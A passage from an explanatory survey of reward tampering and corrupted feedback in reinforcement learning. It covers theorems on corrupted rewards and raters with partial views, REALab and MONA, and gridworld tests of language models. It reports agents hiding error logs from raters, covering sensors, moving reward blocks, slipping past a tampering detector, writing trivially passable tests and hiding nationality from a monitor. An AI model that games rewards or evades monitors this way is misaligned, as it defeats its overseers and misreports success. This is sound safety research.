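| Clean the room, then stop | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Clean the room, then fix the photograph | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Clean the room, then close and clean the corridor | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

When the calculation holds the lens at its default, the robot gains nothing from the photograph. If the corridor is also treated as delicate, the robot gains nothing by closing it either, and a tiny penalty for effort would make it stop after cleaning the room. Even over a hundred hours, the robot would gain nothing from the photograph, because the calculation assumes a clear lens and any dirt on the floor lowers the score.

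A path-specific objective treats broken sensors and over-broad ones alike, unlike the definition of tampering. It can remove the reason that a reward based on a thermometer's reading gives a robot to run the oven, as long as the designers know about the oven and can simulate the heat of the house without the robot's interference.

The paper's own example involves a melting ice cream. An agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. If the agent's calculation instead holds the person's position fixed at "on the path", the short path appears to earn nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent updates the position and takes the short path.

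Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful. They also test an agent that moves randomly 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then uses the open path. Its reward averages 1.43, or 0.9 when they subtract 11 for each push, as an all-knowing designer might. With the same subtraction, the path-specific agent that makes no random moves averages 1 and the standard agent averages −1.

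But an agent with no reason to push the person in also has no reason to pull them out. Similarly, the cleaning robot would have no reason to wipe dust off the lens. And if someone else covered the lens, and the calculation held it in that state, the robot would treat the reading as fixed and have no reason to clean.

The choice of default therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled default to be a simulation of how the delicate variable would change under a policy that the designers trust. If that is too difficult, the designers can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its present value. Two earlier methods also hold a variable at its present value. In current-reward-function optimization it is the reward function, and in the recommender that learns from predicted clicks it is the user's preferences.

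They also tried the method on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. The designers wanted the system to earn loyalty by giving good service, so they treated only the users' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, all three defaults reduced the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. They did so without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

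This happens because removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. The cleaning robot's lens is probably stable, since a robot that mops floors is unlikely to cover it by accident, but the preferences in the simulation were unstable. Farquhar and colleagues say that one natural behaviour with a bad outcome is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but they don't know how to prove stability.

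The designers also need a causal diagram of the real setting, where it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables. Beyond a single time step, they generally can't learn the effects along chosen paths from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They have to measure things such as beliefs, and deciding which variables are delicate is partly an ethical question.

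None of this helps when the misleading path is the one the task requires. In the room with the rug, sweeping dirt under the rug raises the sensor reading by making the visible floor cleaner. The designers can't remove that path from the objective because real cleaning is rewarded through it too, so they have to change what the reward counts as a clean room.

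## Theorems on learning from feedback that sees only part of the world

Fixing the reward in the room with the rug requires distinguishing a floor the robot has cleaned from one with dirt under the rug. The ceiling camera can't do this, so the information has to come from somewhere else. Several theorems show what information would be enough and how badly an agent can do without it.

### When any reward might be wrong

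Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a world in which every state s has an intended reward r(s), which they call the true reward, and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The observed reward is

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s))

where C is a corruption function. Where the sensor works, C returns the intended reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C turns any intended reward into 1. The model ignores how the error came about. A photograph over the lens counts as corruption, and so does a camera that takes in the corridor, as long as the observed reward differs from the intended one.

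An agent's regret is the intended reward it misses compared with an optimal agent that knows from the start which world it is in. Since the real agent doesn't know this, its performance is measured by its worst-case regret over the class M of all the worlds it might be in.

Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible. For any policy π,

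Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ · max Reg(M, π′)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. In words, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst policy there is.

A case with two states and invented numbers shows why. The robot can spend each of 100 steps in the shower or in the kitchen, and it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. There are two worlds in which it would see this:

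| World | Intended reward, shower | Intended reward, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor works in both rooms | 1 | 0 |
| The sensor reverses the reward in both rooms | 0 | 1 |

If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, its regret is 100(1 − f) in the first world and 100f in the second. The larger of these is at least 50, and it reaches 100 if the robot always picks the same room. The robot's observations give no evidence for either world, so it can do no better than split its time equally. The general proof constructs the second world in the same way, by replacing r with 1 − r everywhere and adjusting C so that the agent sees no change.

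Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the intended one. They therefore assume that some states, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, are known to be safe, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Assuming instead that all errors are small would rule out the shower example, where the error is large.

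Even with the limit on corrupt states, an agent that sees only the reward of the state it is in isn't guaranteed low regret. This holds even when the world is easy, with many rewarding states and no traps, and the agent can stay in any state it likes. For some classes of such worlds with n risky states, of which two or more may be corrupt, the long-run regret per step is still 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 with a hundred risky states.

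This applies both to an agent that maximizes observed reward and to one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the intended reward. The second agent wouldn't stand in the shower just because the observed reward there is high. But it can't find out which states are corrupt, so it favours whichever observed value seems the best evidence of a high intended reward, and a corrupt state may produce that same value.

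### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is broken, so nothing it observes elsewhere can show that the reading is false. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another.

Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent can observe the rewards of both states from either one. From each state, it sees a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either number were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both numbers are right. An agent that sees only the reward of its current state would observe the same 0 and 1, but the intended rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

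Suppose the agent can travel between any two states, and at most q states give wrong feedback about any given state. The agent can then learn every intended reward, and its regret per step falls to zero in the long run, if it can get feedback about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the feedback is right.

The learning time is finite but may be very long. The proof uses an agent that moves at random and bounds its expected learning time by 4D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states and D is the expected travel time between the two states farthest apart. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. A sensible agent would surely learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

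Some kinds of feedback meet the condition better than others. Stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and a person in the lab can carefully evaluate a state that the agent isn't in. Watching a person act is less reliable because it mostly reveals the value of nearby states. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent that, when in a certain state, always sees the person try to stay there. The person may like that state, or the agent may misperceive what people do there. Both explanations predict the same observations, so the agent may settle permanently in the worse state.

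The majority vote relies on errors depending on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that the robot should stand in the shower, the robot gets the same wrong answer in every room. Ten cameras above the rug would fail in the same way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and biased evaluations probably need different assumptions.

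### Choosing at random among good-looking states

If no second source of feedback is available, quantilization can limit the damage. Everitt and colleagues analyse a simple quantilizing agent, which visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at most a fraction x of the states are corrupt, and good states are common enough that, for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ have an intended reward above δ. Then with δ = 1 − √x, the long-run regret per step is at most

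1 − (1 − √x)²

For example, suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. Then δ is about 0.968, and at least 32 states have a true reward that high. The agent has roughly a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0.968, so its regret is at most about 0.06.

An experiment also tested this on a small grid with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard learning method, averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in intended reward. The quantilizing agent with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in intended reward. Its intended reward varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32), as expected of an agent that picks a tile and stays on it.

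The bound is useful only if corrupt states are rare, and a single trick can make them common. The cleaning robot can put the photograph over its lens whatever the floor looks like. If we count each condition of the floor once with a clear lens and once with a covered one, about half of all states are corrupt. With x = 0.5, the bound allows a regret of 0.91.

### Raters who see only the log

A person who rates an AI system's work is also a sensor with a limited view. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and the system trains on that function. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when the raters see only part of each run, such as a log file.

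In this model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value. The probability of choosing the first run is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much better the first run seems and β is how reliably the rater picks the better-looking run. The algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns to reward runs for how good they look.

Let J be the intended reward that a policy earns on average, and J_obs the amount that the rater would expect from seeing its logs. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates its runs and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

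J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can fail relative to a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, E⁺ (the rater's expected overestimation) and J_obs (the return as it appears to the rater) are both higher, so the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, E⁻ (the rater's expected underestimation) and J (the true return) are both lower, so the policy gives up real value while correcting an unfavourable impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss the next steps.

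The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose one policy looks best to the rater but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look it. Compared with the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation, because the first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

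In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the rater dislikes hiding. If the log shows the driver but nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the driver or hid a failure. The table gives J and J_obs for two of the settings tested in the paper.

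| After installing the driver, the agent | J, 50% chance of success | J_obs, rater 50% suspicious | J, 10% chance of success | J_obs, rater 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, normal logging is best, but RLHF selects hiding failures because the rater overestimates the value of doing so by 1.5. RLHF no longer selects hiding if the rater assigns a probability above 5/6 to a silent log meaning a hidden failure. But when the chance of success is only 10%, this suspicion leads to a different mistake. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but the rater mistakes stopping for hiding a failure, so RLHF selects continuing with full logging, even though the installation will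 probably fail.

If the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, J_obs would equal J, so neither failure would occur. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### When modelling the rater removes the ambiguity

Suppose instead that the algorithm knows what the rater believes on seeing each log. It can then infer from the rater's choices the average value, under those beliefs, of all the runs that could have produced that log. Let G be the list of values of all possible runs and B the table of beliefs, so that the averages are BG. Adding any G′ with BG′ = 0 to G leaves every choice the same. Lang and colleagues define the "ambiguity" as the set of all such G′ that some reward function on states could produce. Feedback determines the value of every run, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy, exactly when the ambiguity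 contains only zero.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, which normally leaves no message when it installs successfully. The rater can't tell a silent success from stopping early. Modelling the rater removes the ambiguity in this example, because the other comparisons fix the rewards of all the states that a run passes through when the agent stops early. If stopping early is worth 1, and the rater values the silent log at 3.5 and gives each explanation a 50% chance, a silent success must be worth 6.

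In the CUDA example, the rater's choices don't determine the value of each outcome. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and no other comparison separates the two cases. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the value of success with normal logging changes none of the rater's choices, but an agent trained on those values would suppress errors.

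Lang and colleagues tested ordinary RLHF and a version that models the rater's beliefs, using a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four, while the other version found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicts ambiguity there too.

Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But the model still has to be nearly right, and people don't hold beliefs about the whole state of a computer. They think it would be more practical to model what raters expect about the few features that matter to the reward. Another option is to let raters question the system about what they can't see, which returns to the earlier example of the vault and its reporter.

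### Assistants that interfere for the human's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant with exactly the human's goals should sometimes hide information from the human. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant want the same reward to be high, but only the human knows what that reward is. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human strictly more information.

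The shared goal often leads to openness. Suppose an installation has a 50% chance of success on a machine with logging switched off. The human can then do nothing, which earns 0, or run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment would average −0.5, so the human does nothing. With a log, the human runs it only after a success, and the average is 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging back on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with the human's observations if it knows nothing the human doesn't and the human responds in the best way.

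They find three situations where interference helps the human.

The assistant may know something that it can't tell the human directly. Suppose the human is choosing from a list of ten versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which will work with the other software. If the assistant can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. A human who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. The assistant also doesn't need to hide entries if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, though in practice reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them.

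The assistant may also need to learn what the human wants. For example, the human strongly prefers one of two types of computer, but only one type is available today. The assistant can mislabel one computer as the other type, watch which one the human picks, and use what it learns in many later decisions. The mislabeling makes the human's current choice less informed, and it counts as interference even at the level of the whole policy. It would be unnecessary if the human and the assistant could communicate in both directions.

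Finally, people make mistakes, and less information can make a decision easier. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option. Emmons and colleagues model human choices with the same kind of formula as Lang and colleagues, with β = 1, so mistakes are more common when the options seem close in value. A person who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets about 3.93 on average. The average falls to about 3.86 with the manual, because people often choose wrongly when the values are 1 and 0. The benefit of the summary is small and depends on this model of human error.

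Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products. The human sees half of the attributes that make each product good, and the assistant sees the other half for some of the products. The assistant's only possible action is to hide products. When the assistant had no information of its own, each product it hid lowered the average reward. Hiding more products became worthwhile as the assistant knew more, or when the human chose almost at random. So an assistant that completely shares the human's goals may still hide things, and a designer can't identify a bad objective just by checking whether the assistant interferes with what the human sees.

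### A reward the agent never sees

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, the agent never perceives its reward but can estimate it by an experiment, which may sacrifice some reward. One example is a closed box with levers that can shape scrap metal into paperclips. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but the machinery then moves chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To do well, the agent has to look occasionally and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

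No agent can learn to do well if two states have different rewards but no experiment could ever distinguish them. Kosoy therefore treats two states as the same if every possible course of action would lead to the same probabilities of later observations from both. The reward is a continuous function of these states, and a random mixture of two states has the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose result, on average, equals the reward of the state in which it began.

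Dirt under the rug and a clean floor give the same picture, but they are different states because lifting the rug would reveal the dirt. The designers can therefore value them differently, even if the rug is almost never lifted. If the robot could glue the rug down so that no later test would show what was under it, dirt and a clean floor under the glued rug would become the same state. The designers would then have to give every glued-down rug the same value, presumably a low one.

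Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, averaged over the worlds that the agent considers possible, as the discount factor approaches 1. The agent sees which state it is in but doesn't know what that implies for the reward. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see their colours, but has to weigh some balls to find out which metal is heavier. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and runs an experiment, such as weighing the balls, before picking again. The main term of the bound depends on how varied the possible reward functions are, how long the experiment takes, and how much worse one starting state can be than another. A second term depends on how complicated the world's behaviour might be, and Kosoy warns that this term could matter in practice.

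The bound assumes that the agent can't make an irreversible mistake, which excludes experiments that might destroy the agent or the thing it is measuring. Kosoy suggests adding an adviser who knows which actions are safe, but leaves the proof for later.

### What the designers have to know already

In all of these models, a better learning algorithm can't make up for missing information. To protect against dirt under the rug, designers need a source of information that responds to it, such as a caretaker who lifts the rug, a camera underneath, or a robot that stops to look. They also need to know something about that source. With several reports, they need a limit on how many can be wrong. With a rater, they need to know what the rater assumes about the parts of the room out of view. With an experiment, the result has to depend on the dirt.

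These assumptions have to hold even in situations the agent hasn't created yet. In the corrupt reward model, q limits the number of corrupt states among all those that could occur, including any the agent could create by tampering. A safe state has to give accurate feedback whatever the agent did before reaching it. A hundred honest reports from the caretaker are good evidence about the caretaker, but little evidence that the next report would be accurate if the robot had meanwhile learned to deceive the caretaker.

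## Experiments in small simulated worlds

A theorem can show that an agent would get more reward by deceiving its caretaker, but it can't show that a learning program would discover how to do so. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in small simulated worlds, where they know the true state at every step and can compare the reward an agent receives with the result they wanted.

### Tomatoes and a bucket

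*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for programs that train neural networks by trial and error. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. The agent receives the observed reward but never sees a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designers want.

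In the tomato-watering grid, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while the hidden score is the number that are watered. Another tile holds a bucket. Stepping there represents putting the bucket over the agent's head, which makes every tomato look watered even as the plants keep drying. If the agent stayed on that tile for a whole episode, it would get the highest possible reward, but only about 5% of the tomatoes that were wet at the start would still be wet at the end.

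Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. They ran each program 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both programs learned to collect high reward by altering what they saw, but did badly on the hidden score.

This experiment tests input tampering, much like the grid with the fake diamonds. It doesn't test the effect of a longer horizon, because every agent used the same discount factor, 0.99.

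Nothing built into the programs could have prevented this result. Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the agent has no way to know the bucket tile isn't a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. They reply that designers of real systems will also make mistakes in their rewards, so it is worth looking for agents that follow the spirit of an objective. But they accept that such an agent would need more information, such as human feedback about situations it hasn't visited. The no-free-lunch theorem supports the same conclusion. A better algorithm that learned only from the observed reward would just find the bucket sooner.

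### Language models in the same grids

Nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested language models in text versions of the same worlds. In the tomato grid, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which ("Thinking") reasons at length before it acts. They didn't train the models on the task. The prompt showed the grid as characters and gave the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and a short history, but it didn't mention a goal or a reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

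| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The study does not report how often each model stood on the bucket tile, but a gap between a model's two scores suggests that it spent some time there. The Instruct model's two scores matched in every batch of episodes, so it probably never used the bucket. It also kept the most tomatoes watered.

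The gaps are only weak evidence that the other three models were gaming the reward. These models had no information about the reward, and a model could have walked onto the bucket because it looked important. The Thinking model made a similar mistake in another grid, where a certain tile may shut the agent down. It mistook the tile for an item to collect, walked straight into it, and got a high safety score by accident.

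In the boat race, another of the 2017 grids, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. Its reward comes from entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. The Thinking model scored 48.42 without being told the goal. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the tomatoes.

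The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four other grids, leaving out the tomato grid. The training method, GRPO, makes several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that received more reward than the rest. Before training, all the models had poor observed and hidden rewards. After training on the boat race, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

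In another grid, a shortcut crosses a tile that deducts 30 points from the observed reward only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts them. The largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one, although its training stopped before it had fully settled.

The researchers tried to close these gaps by giving the models credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, showing them ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding more varied output. None of this worked, and a stronger reward for variety made the models incoherent. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. The researchers attribute this to a capable model finding the nearest reward immediately and so never trying the safer route. Both grids leave the sensor intact, so they test reward hacking without tampering.

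### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The bucket works because a programmer wrote a special rule for it. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wanted tampering to arise instead from the ordinary physics of a simulated world. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the world can affect. REALab removes that channel and stores the reward in objects that the agent can push, carry or throw.

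The usual storage device, called a register, is a pair of blocks. Its value is the distance between them along one axis:

reading = position of the offset block − position of the base block

To store a new number, the system moves the offset block to the right distance from where the base block originally stood. Suppose the base starts at 0 and the system stores a reward of 1. If the agent shoves the offset block 50 units further away, the reading is 51 until the next reward resets it. If the agent instead drags the base block to −50, every later reading is 50 too high. (The distances are invented.)

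In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent walks around a three-dimensional room and collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The experimenters judge the agent by the apples it collects, but the agent never sees this true score directly.

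An agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the registers alone.

REALab allows both kinds of tampering. One register holds the apple count that the reward program reads, and moving it is input tampering. Another holds the reward the program computes. Moving that register has the same effect as rewriting the program, so it corresponds to reward function tampering. The experimenters measure tampering by comparing the number written to a register with the number later read from it. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally bumping into a block, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

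### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in REALab. The agents learn from approval, a score for how good an action is in the long run, so an agent only has to maximize its next score. But if the agent asks for approval of the action it is taking, and that action moves the register, the action raises its own score.

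Decoupled approval breaks this connection. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer. This is like asking about the shower from the kitchen, except that the agent asks about a different action rather than a different place.

In a small example from the paper, a good action deserves an approval of 1. A tampering action deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes sees 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asks about, so the average scores are 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering. The good action's average stays 1 point higher however often the agent tampers.

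Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. For the policy gradient version, which adjusts action probabilities directly, the average update is the same as without tampering.

The version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score, needs a correction. When the agent favours tampering, it both asks about tampering and tampers more often. High scores then tend to coincide with questions about tampering, even though the questions didn't cause them. The correction gives more weight to answers about actions that the agent rarely asks about. In 98 of 100 runs of the small example, the corrected agent preferred the good action on more than 80% of steps. Without the correction this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

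The next table gives the results for Unlock Door. An episode counts as tampering if the reading differed from the stored number by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
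| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline, an agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks. It disturbed them in 6% of episodes, and the best decoupled agent did so no more often.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The plain approval agents gathered apples as intended and picked up a register only when their route took them next to one, because they had no reason to walk across the room for a later benefit. This suggests that a short horizon helps, but these agents also received a different kind of feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, and it cut tampering from 26% to 12% in one pair of agents and from 18% to 6% in the other.

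Decoupling made no such difference in another task, Seek-Avoid. Agents trained with ordinary reward learning tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3%. The experimenters had trained the approver to penalize tampering in Seek-Avoid, whereas the approver in Unlock Door ignored it.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognize tampering. It missed no tampering episodes when the experimenters checked it on an agent not used in its training. They then made its output a penalty and ended any episode in which it gave tampering a probability above 50%. The agent trained with this penalty eventually learned to circle between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

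The guarantee for decoupled approval depends on the assumption that corruption affects all questions alike. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions could raise the score only for questions about those same actions. For example, a cleaning robot might persuade its caretaker that a photograph over the lens keeps out dust, and the caretaker would then approve of the photograph whenever the robot asked about it. The method also needs accurate approval. In these experiments, approval came from a network trained with secure access to the true reward, not from people.

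### A camera and some boxes

In Unlock Door, an agent standing beside a register can tamper in a single move. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy problem in 2015 in which cheating takes preparation. A robot can push six boxes around a grid of 5 by 7 cells with a hole in one corner. The designers want exactly one box in the hole. The robot has a high chance of earning a reward for each box it pushes in, and a camera watching the bottom row ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the robot can block the camera's view with one box and then push several others into the hole.

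An early JavaScript implementation tested a standard deep Q-learning agent on this problem, with the chance of a reward lowered from 99% to 80%. The agent seemed to learn to push a box into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to move a box into the bottom row first by about 30,000. It was hard to tell from its moves what it had learned, so this evidence is anecdotal.

Some invented timings show how the horizon matters. Suppose the honest plan scores once, at step 5, and the plan that blocks the camera scores at steps 10 and 15. With discount factor γ, blocking the camera is better when

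γ⁹ + γ¹⁴ > γ⁴

which is true when γ is above about 0.91. A more short-sighted robot would push in one box, as the designers intended.

Farquhar and colleagues later built their own version, called Camera Dropbox, to test the training method MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The desired behaviour is to score with one block, and the hack is to obstruct the camera and score twice. The agent learned the hack with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with MONA. Of all these worlds, this one is the closest to the cleaning robot that covers its lens, because the hack is input tampering that is rewarded only several steps later.

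### Training with foresight from the overseer

An agent trained with MONA doesn't count later rewards. It chooses the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer judged useful in advance.

Pushing a box in front of the camera brings no immediate reward. Ordinary training makes the move attractive because the agent learns that it can then score twice. Under MONA, only the overseer's approval could make the move attractive. The overseer can withhold approval because it sees no good reason for the move, even if it doesn't recognize the move as cheating.

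The approval in MONA can come from people, a hand-written rule, a trained model, or a long research project, but it must not depend on observing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues report that multi-step hacking can return if the approval depends on those observations. They also find that fairly noisy approval can work well. They use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its present approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

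Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as a set in which every correct answer is the same. In the other, the model rewrote loan applications before deciding on them, while a monitor checked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in a form the monitor missed. Training with MONA prevented both reward hacks.

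However, a MONA agent won't learn good plans if the overseer can't see why they are good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. They don't recommend training current systems with MONA, because reward hacking does limited damage today, but see the method as preparation for much more capable systems.

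The observed reward can also make this loss in performance look larger than it is. In the programming task, the MONA model scored lower than the ordinary model on the training reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. Like MONA, the plain approval agents in REALab maximized only the next approval, and they still grabbed any register within reach. What counts as one step depends on how the designers define an action. The invented cleaning robot needs two hours to close and clean the corridor, so MONA would remove its reason to start unless the overseer approved. If "close and clean the corridor" were a single command, the robot would get the higher reading in one step. This is less of a problem for Boxed Myopic AI because of its sealed room.

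### What hand-built worlds leave out

None of these experiments isolates the problem of a sensor reading that covers more than the designers intended. The bucket, the movable blocks and the blocked camera all break the link between the world and the reading. The boat race has a working sensor, but its reward leaves out part of what the designers want instead of including something extra. Kumar and colleagues deliberately assume that the feedback is accurate before anyone tampers with it, so REALab excludes the corridor problem.

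An easily built experiment could use a room and a corridor, give the agent no way to tamper, and compare a camera that sees both spaces with one cropped to the room. Experimenters could vary the horizon and measure how much more effort the agent spends on controlling the corridor. The causal diagrams and the cleaning-robot arithmetic imply an increase for an ideal planner, but a learning program might not find the plan.

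We also can't infer from these tampering rates how common tampering would be elsewhere. The designers put the bucket on a reachable tile, and in REALab they had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples because agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering when the registers were too far away. The 78% rate for ordinary reward learning therefore comes from a room arranged so that agents could discover how to tamper.

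These worlds also contain no people who might object. An agent can stand on the bucket tile for the whole episode without anyone taking the bucket away, so the tomato grid can't test Cohen's argument that a capable agent would secure its camera against interference. REALab's agents can change a number, but they can't change their own code or a person's mind.

A failure in a small simulated world is more informative than a success. Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated setting, but that a test suite can't prove the absence of a problem. For example, the detector in REALab passed its first check and failed only after an agent had trained against it.

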